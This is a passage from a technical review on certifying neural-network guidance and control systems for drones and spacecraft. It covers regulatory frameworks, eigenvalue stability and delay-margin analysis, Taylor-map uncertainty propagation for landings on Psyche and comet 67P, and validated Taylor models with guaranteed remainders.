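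None of the three frameworks currently covers learning in flight. EASA began with supervised learning done before flight, the draft standard covers only supervised models that no longer adapt, and the FAA's initial approvals are for models that stay fixed after deployment. Behavioural cloning counts as supervised learning, but reinforcement learning does not, even if the controller's weights never change in flight. This is awkward because the networks that Holt and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning generally coped better with disturbances. EASA's proposed new issue adds reinforcement learning. SAE and EUROCAE have left it to a second issue of their standard, and EUROCAE expects a study of the gaps by June 2027.

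EASA has been the most explicit about formal methods. In 2023, EASA and Collins reported that these methods can help check a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, although the tools need to scale better. Their demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. "Stability" here means a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, and the bearing network is not part of any feedback loop. The FAA's strategy includes further research into verification methods, and the SAE and EUROCAE presentation doesn't mention formal methods. A team that wants credit for a proof of closed-loop stability would therefore probably have to agree the details with the regulator.

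### What a spacecraft needs

The customer for a space mission, such as ESA, decides in its contracts which engineering standards apply. Aviation regulators do not certify space probes. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes these standards for European missions, published a machine learning handbook in 2024, but its handbooks give advice rather than binding requirements.

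The 2023 review by Izzo and colleagues lists what a guidance and control network would have to demonstrate. It must be robust to uncertainty in the vehicle's parameters, such as its mass, and in its dynamics, such as sloshing fuel. It must tolerate sensor noise and communication delays, and its safety and performance must be comparable to those of modern conventional controllers.

The review also lists compatibility with fault detection, isolation and recovery as a requirement. These are the on-board routines that notice a failure, identify the faulty part and restore the spacecraft to a working condition. Compatibility may be harder to achieve with a network. With a tracking controller, a large deviation from the planned trajectory is an obvious warning sign. A guidance and control network has no planned trajectory, so a monitor needs another reference, such as the acceleration that the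 model predicts. If the recovery routine shuts down a thruster, the network is flying a spacecraft that it may never have trained on, and a proof for the healthy spacecraft no longer applies. The analyst has to include the degraded configurations in the model or state that the claim holds only until a fault occurs.

One response is to have the network indicate how far its output can be trusted. The EU-funded project TRUST plans to build measurable safety indicators into a spacecraft guidance network. CORDIS's *Transforming Reliable Universal Spacecraft Trajectory neural model with safety feedback* calls these indicators essential for wider acceptance by industry, but it describes the project's aims, and the indicators would themselves need validation.

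### What to write down before starting

The record should begin with the exact network that will fly, including its weights and the precision of its arithmetic. The analyst has to repeat the proof after any retraining. The record should then give the vehicle's equations, how often the network updates its command, the delay before the command takes effect and the limits of the motors. Every uncertainty needs a number and a reason for believing it. The property needs a tolerance and a time. Without them, "reaches the target" could mean within a metre after ten seconds or within a kilometre after a year.

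The operating range needs separate entries for the states in which the vehicle may start and the states it may pass through, which often differ. Izzo and colleagues report in their review that many cloned networks have become unstable because the vehicle left the states their training data covered.

A proof can cover a range wider than the training data if it analyses what the network computes across that range. An argument that relies on the network's measured accuracy is not valid there. For example, an analyst might treat the network as the optimal controller plus an error of at most 1%, as measured on test data. Outside the data the error could be 50%, which would make the proof's assumption false. The analyst can fix this by narrowing the range, extending the data, or analysing the network itself instead of an idealised version of it.

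Leaving out saturation, the limit on what the motors can deliver, is just as serious. For small deviations tanh(x) is nearly equal to x, and replacing it with x turns the one-neuron loop into dx/dt = x − 2x = −x. In that equation every deviation dies out, however large, but the real controller already fails at a deviation of 2. Motor limits may also change in flight. In the drone tests that Izzo and colleagues review, the network needed the current maximum motor speed to stay on its optimal path.

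A property that holds in a model without delay can fail once delay is included, even for tiny deviations. If the one-neuron controller acts on a measurement that is 0.7 time units old, it keeps pushing in the same direction after the tilt has reversed. Small tilts then become growing oscillations, although the equation without the delay is stable.

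## Checking stability and delay tolerance near the target state

The one-neuron controller works without a delay and fails with a delay of 0.7, so the longest delay it tolerates lies between the two. Engineers can calculate this limit without running a simulation, even for a network with thousands of parameters. The calculation uses linearisation, which approximates the closed loop by linear equations near the equilibrium. The approximation is only good for small deviations, but engineers can use it to prove that the vehicle returns to equilibrium after them.

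### Linearising a trained network

Let δ be a small deviation from the equilibrium x_e. To a first approximation it obeys

dδ/dt = A δ, with A = A_s + A_N

The vehicle's part, A_s = ∂f/∂x, describes how the deviation changes the motion while the command stays the same. The network's part, A_N = (∂f/∂u)(∂N/∂x), describes how the deviation changes the command and how that change in command changes the motion. For a vehicle with five state variables, all three matrices are 5 × 5.

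The solutions of this equation are combinations of terms that vary as exp(λt), where the λ are the eigenvalues of A, the numbers that satisfy det(A − λI) = 0. A term decays if the real part of λ is negative and grows if it is positive, and a nonzero imaginary part makes it oscillate. The equilibrium of the full nonlinear closed loop is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive real part. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the linear equations don't determine whether the equilibrium is stable.

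The procedure Izzo and colleagues proposed in 2018 first finds the network's true equilibrium, which is rarely exactly at the target. Their quadcopter has five state variables: two positions, two velocities and the pitch angle. The network sets the total thrust and the pitch rate. At an equilibrium the drone must be level and at rest, so only its two position coordinates are unknown. A root-finding algorithm searches near the target for the position where the network commands thrust equal to the drone's weight and zero pitch rate.

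The next step is to find the network's slope ∂N/∂x at that point. For a network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives

∂N/∂x = W₂ · D · W₁

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each neuron's activation function. Every further layer adds another pair of factors. Automatic differentiation is software that applies the chain rule through all the layers, so the result is exact up to rounding. Machine learning libraries already include it, because training needs derivatives too.

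The vehicle's part comes from the equations of motion, which Tailor and Izzo (2019) give in *Learning the optimal state-feedback via supervised imitation learning* for a quadcopter of this kind, with a mass of about 0.39 kg and a drag coefficient of 0.5. If the thrust stays equal to the weight and the pitch rate stays at zero, the eigenvalues at hover are −0.5 twice and 0 three times. Drag slows the drone, but nothing levels it or brings it back to its position, so all of the restoring effect has to come from A_N. Without it, a tilt of 0.01 radians persists and accelerates the drone sideways at about 0.1 m/s².

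The vertical motion shows how the network supplies it. Suppose that near hover the network reduces the thrust by k_h newtons for each metre that the drone is too high and by k_v newtons for each metre per second that it climbs. With mass m and drag coefficient β, the eigenvalues for the vertical motion satisfy

λ² + (β + k_v/m) λ + k_h/m = 0

Both roots have negative real parts when both coefficients are positive, so k_h must be positive and k_v must not be too far below zero. An engineer would choose k_h and k_v as gains in a conventional controller, but in a network they are entries of ∂N/∂x and are unknown until someone computes the derivative.

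For the one-neuron controller the matrices are single numbers. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so A_s = 1, A_N = −2 and

λ = 1 − 2 = −1

The equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and a small tilt shrinks to about 37% of its size each unit of time. The weaker controller u = −0.5 tanh(x) gives λ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which confirms that it cannot hold the vehicle.

### Adding a delay

Estimating the state, evaluating the network and changing the speed of the motors all take time. The simplest model combines these into one constant delay τ, so that the network responds to the state as it was τ seconds earlier. The linear equation becomes

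dδ/dt = A_s δ(t) + A_N δ(t − τ)

For a solution that varies as exp(λt), going back by τ multiplies the deviation by exp(−λτ). The eigenvalue condition is then

det(A_s + A_N exp(−λτ) − λI) = 0

Only the network's part has the extra factor, because gravity and drag act on the drone's present state. The delay doesn't move the equilibrium, because a state that never changes has the same value now as it did τ earlier. As τ grows from zero, the roots λ move continuously, and the delay margin is the value of τ at which one of them first reaches the imaginary axis.

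In the one-neuron example the condition is λ = 1 − 2 exp(−λτ). At the limit of stability λ = iω, where ω is the frequency of an oscillation that neither grows nor dies out. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives

1 = 2 cos(ωτ) and ω = 2 sin(ωτ)

The first equation requires ωτ = π/3, and the second then gives ω = √3. The delay margin is

τ = π/(3√3) ≈ 0.60

or 0.60 s if time is in seconds. At this delay a small tilt swings back and forth about every 3.6 s indefinitely. With a longer delay the swings grow.

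For a real network a computer has to find the roots, and there are infinitely many because λ appears inside an exponential. Izzo and colleagues start the search with a Padé approximation, which replaces the exponential by a ratio of polynomials. The simplest version is

exp(−λτ) ≈ (1 − λτ/2) / (1 + λτ/2)

This turns the condition into a polynomial equation, which has a finite number of roots that standard software can find. The program then uses these roots as starting points for a numerical search on the exact equation.

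That second search matters. For the one-neuron controller, the approximation gives

(τ/2) λ² + (1 − 3τ/2) λ + 1 = 0

whose roots reach the imaginary axis at τ = 2/3. This is 10% above the true margin, so an engineer who relied on the approximation alone would accept some delays that destabilise the vehicle. At a delay of 0.7, the approximate roots are 0.07 ± 1.69i, and a few steps of Newton's method move them to the exact values of about 0.19 ± 1.56i.

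A search from a few starting points could still miss a root. To guard against this, the analyst can scan all frequencies up to ‖A_s‖ + ‖A_N‖, the sum of the two matrices' norms, and check that no root crosses the imaginary axis at a shorter delay. The scan can stop there because a root on the imaginary axis can't have a higher frequency. In the one-neuron example, the range ends at 3 and the crossing is at a frequency of 1.73.

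### The 27 quadcopter networks

Izzo and colleagues applied this procedure to 27 networks, with one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons each. They trained the networks by behavioural cloning on 200,000 optimal trajectories that all ended at the same hover state. Each trajectory supplied 59 state-action pairs, for 11.8 million in total.

All 27 networks were stable at hover, but they differed widely in how much delay they tolerated. The table lists their delay margins beside the errors that Tailor and Izzo report for networks of the same sizes and activation function. The error is the average difference from the optimal command, in units of that command's standard deviation.

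| Hidden layers | Delay margin | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.134 to 0.140 s | 0.028 to 0.032 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.022 to 0.091 s | 0.006 to 0.011 |

The networks that imitated the optimum least accurately tolerated the most delay. Even the most delay-tolerant of the deeper networks had a delay margin about a third shorter than that of any network with a single hidden layer.

A delay margin of 0.022 s is uncomfortably small. Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019), in *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, attribute the delay in a real quadcopter to factors including the time needed to compute the state and the inertia of the rotors. They simulated delays of 0.018 s, which would use up most of that margin, and 0.036 s, which would exceed it.

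An engineer with slow electronics might therefore prefer the less accurate network. The loss of performance is fairly small. In Tailor and Izzo's tests, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons flew trajectories 1.7% worse than the optimum, compared with 0.2% for three hidden layers. These networks used a different activation function, but both kinds came similarly close to the optimum. The simpler network also settled further from the target and took longer to do so.

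A well-trained network can still be unstable at its target, so the results for the 27 networks can't be assumed to hold for every network. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2022) applies the same eigenvalue test to two harder problems: a simulated fixed-wing drone with 13 state variables and an unstable fluid-like system with 64. Some ordinary networks for the drone were accurate on test data but unstable even for tiny deviations from the target. For the fluid-like system, ordinary networks became stable only once they were very accurate.

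Several advantages may explain the quadcopter study's perfect record. It used 200,000 trajectories for five state variables, while Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues used at most 256 for the 13 variables of their drone. The quadcopter also drifts without control, whereas the 64-variable system diverges, which makes it harder to stabilize. Izzo and colleagues had also corrected the training data at the target.

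Simulations can miss an instability of this kind. The earlier paper *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) shows a simulation of the 64-variable system that follows the optimal trajectory closely until about t = 15 and then becomes unstable. Someone who stopped the simulation at t = 10 would have counted it as a success. Checking the eigenvalues reveals such a fault without having to choose how long to simulate.

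### Why a small training error does not predict the margin

The training error measures how far the network's commands are from the optimal ones, averaged over millions of states. A network with a low training error can still have a poor delay margin, because the margin depends on the network's slope at a single state, and two functions with almost the same values can have very different slopes.

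Suppose that training leaves a small ripple in the one-neuron controller:

u = −2 tanh(x) − 0.01 sin(100x)

The ripple never changes the command by more than 0.01, which is 0.5% of the maximum. But its slope at zero is −1, so A_N changes from −2 to −3 and the delay margin falls from 0.60 to 0.44. A ripple of +0.01 sin(150x) would instead change A_N to −0.5 and make the equilibrium unstable. The vehicle would then move away from zero and settle about 0.01 to one side. This offset may be harmless, so an unstable eigenvalue doesn't always mean a crash. But the vehicle would no longer hold the state that the analyst checked.

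Steeper control generally tolerates less delay. If the controller is u = −k tanh(x) with k greater than 1, the eigenvalue without delay is 1 − k and the delay margin is

τ = arccos(1/k) / √(k² − 1)

This gives 0.75 for k = 1.5, 0.60 for k = 2 and 0.28 for k = 5. A larger k makes small tilts die out faster when there is no delay, but it also makes the controller react more strongly to old information.

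The better imitators may have tolerated less delay because their feedback was steeper near the target. An optimal trajectory reaches the target in a finite time, but a closed loop with a finite slope at its equilibrium slows down as it gets closer and never quite arrives. The exact optimal feedback must therefore either jump or become infinitely steep at the target. A network with a smooth activation function can only approximate this with a finite slope, and one that imitates the optimum more closely will probably be steeper.

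Tailor and Izzo's measured settling times fit this explanation. Their network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons took about 8.3 s to go from within 10⁻³ of its equilibrium to within 10⁻⁵, while the network with three such layers took 1.3 s. These times correspond to slowest eigenvalues with real parts of roughly −0.6 and −3.5 per second, so the deeper network does react more strongly near hover.

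The delay margins varied threefold among the eight networks with nearly equal training errors, so either steepness does not fully explain the margins or training error is a poor guide to steepness. Chance may account for some of the variation. Tailor and Izzo trained each architecture only once and warn that their error figures are not definitive, and a second training run could produce a different slope at hover. The practical answer is to compute the margin for every trained network. A team could also train several networks and keep one that is both accurate and tolerant of delay.

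### Errors that can spoil the calculation

An analyst who linearises at the target instead of the true equilibrium is studying a state the drone doesn't stay in. For the 27 networks, the two were roughly a millimetre to a centimetre apart, which is negligible for most drones. The networks that Tailor and Izzo trained to minimise time settled farther away, between 1.4 and 10.6 cm from the target. The fixed-wing networks of Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues often had equilibria far from the target, which means permanent errors in altitude, course and attitude even when the equilibrium is stable.

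The size of the offset depends on the command error at the target and on how strongly the loop corrects deviations. If the one-neuron controller's command is wrong by a small constant e, the vehicle settles where −x + e = 0, at an offset of e. If the neuron's output weight were −1.1 instead of −2, the loop would still be stable, but the offset would be 10e. An analyst cannot determine the offset from the eigenvalues alone, so they should report the position of the equilibrium as well.

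Much of the command error comes from inconsistent training data at the target, where the solver continues the previous command. One training pair in 59 describes this state. Tailor and Izzo noticed the effect by accident when they changed the range of starting states. The average command recorded at the target moved closer to the hover command, and the networks then settled much closer to the target.

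Overwriting those commands with the hover command, as Izzo and colleagues did, specifies the network's output at the target but not its slope there. States just short of the target keep their original commands, which may be quite different. The slope the analyst computes therefore depends partly on how the network interpolates between the edited point and its neighbours, and it may not resemble anything in the optimal control problem.

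The activation function can also cause trouble. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which has a slope of 0 for negative inputs, a slope of 1 for positive inputs and a kink at zero. At a kink the derivative doesn't exist. Consider a controller with two ReLU neurons:

u = −2 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x)

No single matrix A describes the loop on both sides of zero tilt. The loop's eigenvalue is −1 for positive tilts, so the vehicle recovers, and 0.5 for negative tilts, so it tips over.

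Software may not flag an equilibrium that lies on a kink, because many libraries assign ReLU a slope of 0 there. If the second weight above were 2 instead of 0.5, the controller would equal −2x everywhere and be stable, but automatic differentiation at x = 0 would return a slope of 0, and therefore an eigenvalue of 1. In a large ReLU network, the equilibrium is unlikely to lie exactly on a kink, but it may lie very close to one, and the linear equations then hold only up to that kink.

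Izzo and colleagues avoided the problem by using softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which resembles ReLU but has a smooth bend instead of a kink. Tailor and Izzo found that softplus networks were about as accurate as ReLU networks and produced smoother commands, so there is little reason to prefer ReLU for a controller that someone will have to analyse. But smoothness doesn't guarantee that the linear equations stay accurate over a useful distance from the target state, because a softplus network with large weights can bend almost as sharply as a ReLU network.

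### What the result leaves out

Eigenvalues do not show how far the system can deviate from the target state before the linear equations fail. The one-neuron controller loses control from a starting tilt of 2, which cannot be inferred from the eigenvalue of −1. Finding its region of attraction requires a different method.

The delay margin has the same limitation. Using a model that included the rotation rate as a sixth state variable, Li and colleagues calculated a margin of 0.0638 s for a quadcopter network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. A delay of 0.036 s is below this margin, so the drone should hover stably. Yet when they simulated a complete manoeuvre with delays increasing to 0.036 s, the drone eventually could neither follow the optimal trajectory nor hover at the end of it.

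Li and colleagues explain that the margin mostly describes stability in hover, while they were more interested in the rest of the flight. The two results are compatible if the delayed drone reaches the target moving or tilting too much for the linear equations to apply. The margin is better treated as an upper limit on the delay a drone can tolerate in flight, since a longer delay rules out a steady hover at that equilibrium.

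The margin also has to cover every source of lag that the model omits. The 2018 model, for example, omits motor lag. In the one-neuron example, a motor that responds to commands with a time constant of 0.1 reduces the tolerable delay by nearly that much, from 0.60 to 0.51. A network that updates its command at fixed intervals adds an average delay of half an interval. The calculation assumes a constant delay, so it doesn't cover a computer whose response time varies from one update to the next.

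Some manoeuvres don't end in an equilibrium. A spacecraft arriving at Mars at the end of a transfer is still moving, and so is a rocket when its landing burn passes an altitude of 22 metres. Without a state at which f(x, N(x)) = 0, there is no fixed matrix A whose eigenvalues could show whether the system is stable. Izzo and colleagues used Taylor maps for such cases.

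## Following uncertainty through a manoeuvre

A spacecraft rarely begins a landing exactly where planned, and its mass may differ from the estimate by a few per cent. If the phase ends with the vehicle still moving, the analyst wants to know how far these initial errors have spread by then. The analyst can estimate this by simulating thousands of slightly different starts, or can use a Taylor map, a polynomial that converts a small change in the initial state into the resulting change in the final state. In 2018, Izzo and colleagues proposed using such maps to study how a neural controller adjusts when a manoeuvre starts slightly off plan.

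### Integrating with polynomials instead of numbers

An ordinary simulation starts from one state and advances it in small time steps, using additions, multiplications and functions such as tanh. To build a Taylor map, the program starts from x_0 + δ, where δ is an unspecified error, and does the same arithmetic with polynomials in δ. After each operation it drops all terms above a chosen order k. With k = 2, for instance, it multiplies

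(1 + 3δ)(2 + δ + δ²) = 2 + 7δ + 4δ² + 3δ³

and keeps 2 + 7δ + 4δ². A neural network poses no special difficulty as long as its activation functions are smooth. At the end of the manoeuvre the program has

x_T ≈ x̄_T + A₁δ + A₂δ² + … + A_kδᵏ

where x̄_T is the final state without any error. When the state has several variables, δ is a vector and the polynomial contains every product of its components up to order k. For the five variables of the 2018 quadcopter, each final variable needs 5 terms at order 1 and 791 at order 7. For a drone model with 16 variables, order 7 would need 245,156.

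In the one-neuron example, f(x) = x − 2 tanh(x) is the rate at which the tilt changes, and the first coefficient has a simple form:

A₁ = f(x_T) / f(x_0)

Two vehicles with slightly different starting tilts pass through the same tilts, one a little later than the other. The delay between them stays constant, so the gap between their tilts grows or shrinks in proportion to how fast the tilt is changing. If the manoeuvre starts at a nominal tilt of 1 and stops at 0.1, an initial error shrinks to about 0.19 of its size. If it starts at 1.8 instead, the error grows slightly, to about 1.06 times its size, because the vehicle begins close to the limit of 1.915, where its tilt changes slowly.

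Near that limit the first-order term is a poor approximation. Adding the second-order term for a start of 1.8 gives

x_T ≈ 0.1 + 1.06δ + 10δ²

A vehicle that starts at 1.85 ends at 0.199. The first-order map gives 0.153 and the second-order map gives 0.178. A vehicle that starts at 1.75 ends at 0.064, so equal starting errors in opposite directions have quite unequal effects.

Engineers can also use the first-order terms to improve a controller. In *Closing the gap*, Origer and Izzo differentiated the final state with respect to the network's weights instead of the initial state, and used these derivatives to retrain networks first trained by behavioural cloning. For a simulated landing on the asteroid Psyche, retraining cut the final position error by 98 to 99% and the final velocity error by 40 to 44%.

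### A sideways move of four metres

Izzo and colleagues built an order-7 map for a quadcopter that moves 4 m sideways and then hovers. The optimal manoeuvre takes 2.06 s, and they continued the integration to 1.5 times that, about 3.1 s, so that the drone could settle. By then the matrix norms of the coefficients of every order were below 0.001. If the omitted terms are negligible, an initial error of size 0.1 changes the final state by about 0.0001.

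The polynomial is useful only for small enough errors. To estimate how small, they applied the ratio test from calculus, which compares the sizes b_j of successive coefficients:

radius ≈ b₆ / b₇

This gave a radius of about 0.1 at the end of the integration. Since the state mixes metres, metres per second and radians, that radius allows an error of 10 cm in position, 10 cm/s in velocity, about 6 degrees in pitch, or a combination of smaller errors. Other units would give a differently shaped region. The region has less than a billionth of the volume of the range in which the training trajectories started.

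The estimated radius was much smaller near the optimal arrival time. In a test with an error of 0.1 in all five variables, the map followed the true trajectory well for most of the flight but failed badly at about 2 s. One likely reason is that when two drones arrive at slightly different times, one may still be braking hard while the other is already level, and a polynomial of modest order has trouble describing such an abrupt difference.

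The 2018 paper states that a map of infinite order, followed for infinite time, would give a formal guarantee for the manoeuvre. A map of order 7 followed for 3.1 s gives numerical evidence. *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability*, which shares an author with the 2018 paper, credits the earlier work with showing that stability guarantees are possible for such networks, but omits this distinction. The eigenvalue test does guarantee stability for sufficiently small deviations from hover. To extend that guarantee to the manoeuvre, an analyst would have to prove that every perturbed drone ends up close enough to hover for it to apply.

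### Ending at a surface instead of a time

A map that ends at a fixed time cannot directly show a spacecraft's speed at an altitude of 1 km, because spacecraft with different masses reach that altitude at different times. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) solves this by ending the map on an event manifold, here the set of all states at that altitude.

They treat the duration as one more variable, so the final state becomes a polynomial in the initial error δ and a change in duration δT. The event is an equation e(x) = 0, for instance altitude minus 1 km. The program solves this equation for δT and substitutes the answer back. To first order, with f the rate of change of the state at the nominal crossing, the two steps are

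δT = −(∇e · A₁δ) / (∇e · f)

δx_event = A₁δ + f δT

The higher-order version inverts the whole polynomial, and the result depends only on the initial error. The denominator ∇e · f measures how quickly the vehicle crosses the surface. If the trajectory is tangent to the surface, the denominator is zero and the inversion fails.

In the one-neuron example, let the event be the moment the tilt reaches 0.1. The final tilt is then always 0.1, so an error in the starting tilt changes only the arrival time. An extra 0.01 of starting tilt delays arrival by 0.019 time units when the starting tilt is 1, and by 0.107 when it is 1.8.

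Origer and colleagues applied the method to three simulated problems with networks of about 2,500 parameters:

| Problem | Typical duration | Surface where the map ends | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the asteroid belt to a circular orbit | 4.6 years | Sphere of influence of the target planet, with a radius of 924,000 km | 8 |
| Landing on Psyche | Minutes to hours | 1 km above the asteroid | 8 |
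| Drone flying through a gate | Seconds | Plane of the gate | 7 |

These surfaces are sensible places to stop. Another guidance scheme would probably take over at the planet's sphere of influence, the region where its gravity dominates. Psyche has an irregular shape, so Origer and colleagues trained a second network, with only 56 parameters, to define the surface 1 km above it. The network's output is zero at that altitude, positive above it and negative below.

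### Working through a landing requirement

Origer and colleagues set a requirement like one a mission might impose. When the spacecraft's initial mass is uncertain by 5%, the controller must bring it to 1 km ± 5 m above Psyche with a relative speed of at most 15 m/s in at least 95% of cases. The altitude tolerance allows for the error of the network that represents the surface, which leaves only the speed to test.

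They assumed that the mass is equally likely to lie anywhere between about 335 and 370 kg. They then used the map to calculate the mean and covariance of the arrival velocity without sampling masses. The average of a polynomial is the sum of its coefficients multiplied by the averages of the powers of δ, and for a uniform error between −a and a these are known exactly:

E[δ] = 0, E[δ²] = a²/3, E[δ³] = 0, E[δ⁴] = a⁴/5

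Acciarini, Lloyd and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Propagation of Non-Gaussian Uncertainties*, extended this technique from normal distributions to any distribution with a moment-generating function, a function whose derivatives at zero are these averages. They tested it on orbits, with no neural network involved. For one orbit near the Moon, the relative error in the covariance was 2.40 with a first-order map, which uses only linear sensitivities, and 0.011 with a second-order map. Higher orders barely improved on the second-order result.

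For the Psyche landing, the mean arrival velocity was about (−7.98, 6.80, −0.42) m/s, a speed of 10.5 m/s. The covariance gives a standard deviation of about 2.0 m/s along that direction. Origer and colleagues assumed that the velocity components are normally distributed, drew samples, and found that 98% met the speed limit.

The normal distribution is a questionable choice here. With a mean of 10.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.0 m/s, the limit is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. With no other information about the distribution, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality guarantees only that about 84% of cases meet the limit, short of the required 95%. The true share could also be higher than 98%. For example, if the arrival speed depended linearly on mass, a uniformly distributed mass would give a uniformly distributed speed with a maximum near 13.9 m/s, and every case would meet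 the limit.

This assumption seems unnecessary when the mass is the only uncertain quantity. The map gives the arrival velocity for each mass, so an engineer could find the masses at which the speed equals 15 m/s and measure what share of the mass range lies on the safe side. With more uncertain quantities, higher moments would help, as Origer and colleagues acknowledge. *Probability of collision in nonlinear dynamics by moment propagation* (2025) estimates the distribution of the squared distance between two spacecraft, because taking the square root can amplify errors in the polynomials. Using the squared speed should work for a speed limit in the same way.

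### From single errors to combined ones

In the group's next paper, *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows*, Izzo, Origer and colleagues (2025) extend the method and test it on errors in several variables at once. They call the coefficients of the map at an event "event transition tensors" and automate their calculation in the open-source software heyoka. A neural ordinary differential equation is an equation of motion that contains a neural network, so the closed loop of any G&CNET is one.

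For a landing on comet 67P, the relative speed must be at most 0.5 m/s at an altitude of 250 m in at least 99% of cases, with initial errors of up to 25 m in position and 0.1 kg in mass. The order-4 map gives a speed below 0.23 m/s in 99.76% of cases. This result is more convincing than the one for Psyche because the calculated speeds are less than half the limit in nearly all cases, so a moderate error in the polynomial would not change the conclusion.

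In the drone case, the initial position may be wrong by 0.5 m and the velocity by 1 m/s. With these errors, the map gives a 98.1% probability that the drone will be within 10 cm of the gate's centre. The paper also covers a small satellite descending without thrust to the asteroid moon Dimorphos. In that case the network represents part of the gravitational field rather than a controller, so the same mathematics can include a learned model of the environment.

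These calculations typically took minutes. They stayed manageable because the analysts selected only a few uncertain variables and kept the order at 4. *Analytical Confidence Boundaries for Non-Gaussian Uncertainty in Perturbed Spacecraft Dynamics* (2026) continues the work of making such calculations more efficient. It calculates only the terms needed for the higher moments instead of storing large, mostly redundant arrays. This would let an analyst describe a lopsided distribution more accurately, but it doesn't bound the error of the underlying polynomial.

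### Whether this certifies a controller

In engineering, "certifying" suggests that somebody has ruled out a wrong answer within stated assumptions. The published calculations don't do this, although Origer and colleagues use the word in their title and Izzo and colleagues write in 2025 that their comet calculation certifies that the controller meets the requirement.

Part of the problem is the estimated radius. A radius of convergence is a property of an infinite series, and the first seven or eight coefficients don't determine it. Consider the function

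1/(1 − x) + 10⁻⁹/(1 − 10x)

The ratio of its sixth and seventh coefficients gives an estimated radius of 0.99. The true radius is 0.1, because the second fraction is infinite at x = 0.1. That fraction contributes too little to the early coefficients to be noticed. This function is artificial, but a trained network can contain small, sharp features that barely affect its low-order derivatives.

Even knowing the radius of convergence exactly would not guarantee accuracy, because a truncated polynomial can be inaccurate inside that radius. The series for 1/(1 − x) converges for |x| < 1, but at x = 0.9 its order-7 polynomial gives 5.7 instead of 10.

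Another weakness of the ratio test that Izzo and colleagues used in 2018 is that its estimates oscillate at low orders, as Acciarini and colleagues found. The 2018 radius of 0.1 therefore looks rather uncertain. Acciarini and colleagues preferred the Cauchy–Hadamard formula, which is based on roots of the coefficients. In their tests on seven orbits, the polynomials stayed accurate inside the Cauchy–Hadamard radius, so the formula is a reasonable guide for similar problems, though they describe it as an approximation when the series is truncated.

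Origer and colleagues point out that the 2024 bounds also apply to only one variable at a time. A real spacecraft will have errors in position, velocity and mass at once, and these can matter in combination even if each would be harmless alone. For example, the series for 1/(1 − a − b) converges when either a or b is 0.6 and the other is zero, but not when both are 0.6.

Origer and colleagues compared their estimated radii with Monte Carlo tests. For each variable, they found the largest range of errors in which the network succeeded in all 10,000 random cases. This range was always larger than the estimated radius. They argue that it must be, because a series cannot converge to a state on the event manifold if the vehicle never reaches the manifold.

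The argument works for a vehicle that misses the surface, but reaching the surface doesn't always mean success. A spacecraft can reach an altitude of 1 km much too fast, and a drone can cross the plane of the gate outside the gate. Origer and colleagues had to add the speed limit to their landing tests because even badly controlled trajectories eventually hit the asteroid. A convergent series may describe these failures accurately. In the one-neuron example, a map centred on a starting tilt of 2.5 converges for small errors and correctly predicts that all the vehicles lose control.

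Checks against simulation make the published results credible. Izzo and colleagues report that Monte Carlo runs of the full equations confirmed the accuracy of their 2025 polynomials. But the evidence for the polynomials then comes from the same kind of sampling that they are supposed to replace. The researchers acknowledge that a fully rigorous proof of accuracy remains an open challenge in the general case.

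The maps also follow errors present at the start. A constant error in thrust can be added as another variable, but sensor noise that changes throughout the flight would require very many variables. Leaving this noise out could be serious, because a map of initial errors cannot reveal a failure that the noise causes. Holt and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulations to test their networks against errors in navigation and thrust.

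### Adding a guaranteed remainder

A validated Taylor model repairs the central mathematical gap. It consists of a polynomial P and an interval I, together with a proof that the exact answer lies in their sum for every error in a stated range D:

x_T(δ) ∈ P(δ) + I for every δ in D

The interval bounds everything that the polynomial leaves out. For the one-neuron vehicle that starts within 0.05 of 1.8, the exact final tilt minus the value of the second-order polynomial is between about −0.008 and 0.021, so a valid interval must contain those values. Adding this interval to the polynomial gives a final tilt between 0.064 and 0.199 for every vehicle in the starting range. Here the interval comes from the exact solution, but for a real network the program has to derive it without knowing that solution.

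It does so by carrying an interval through every operation. When it multiplies two Taylor models, for instance, it keeps the product's terms up to order k and adds a bound on the rest to the new interval. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) explains that similar rules exist for the elementary functions and for integration, which a simulation of the closed loop needs. With outward rounding, the interval can also cover the computer's arithmetic errors. *Set-Based Reachability for Low-Thrust Spacecraft in Two-Body and Cislunar Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a related principle to bound the remainder of a first-order expansion for spacecraft.

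For the Psyche requirement, such a model would remove the need to assume normally distributed velocities. The engineer would look for masses at which even the highest speed the interval allows is below 15 m/s. If these masses made up at least 95% of the range from 335 to 370 kg, the speed requirement would be proved for the equations used, assuming the mass is uniformly distributed. A failure to prove it could mean either that the controller is unsafe or that the interval is too wide.

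Wide intervals are the main drawback. Each operation has to allow for the worst combination of its inputs, even if that combination can never occur, and a network of 2,500 parameters performs thousands of operations at every integration step. The excess width can build up until the bounds are correct but too wide to be useful. Acciarini and colleagues warn that the bounds may not be tight enough, and Izzo and colleagues expect additional computational complexity.

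Dividing the range of initial errors into smaller pieces narrows the interval, because its width scales with the size of the piece raised to the power k + 1. At order 7, halving the range should make the interval about 256 times narrower, as long as truncation dominates the error. However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of uncertain variables. Halving the range of all 16 variables of the racing drone gives 65,536 pieces. The Psyche requirement has only one uncertain quantity, mass, so halving its range gives two pieces, and a rigorous proof would be much easier to attempt there than for the drone.

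## Proving convergence from a whole region of states

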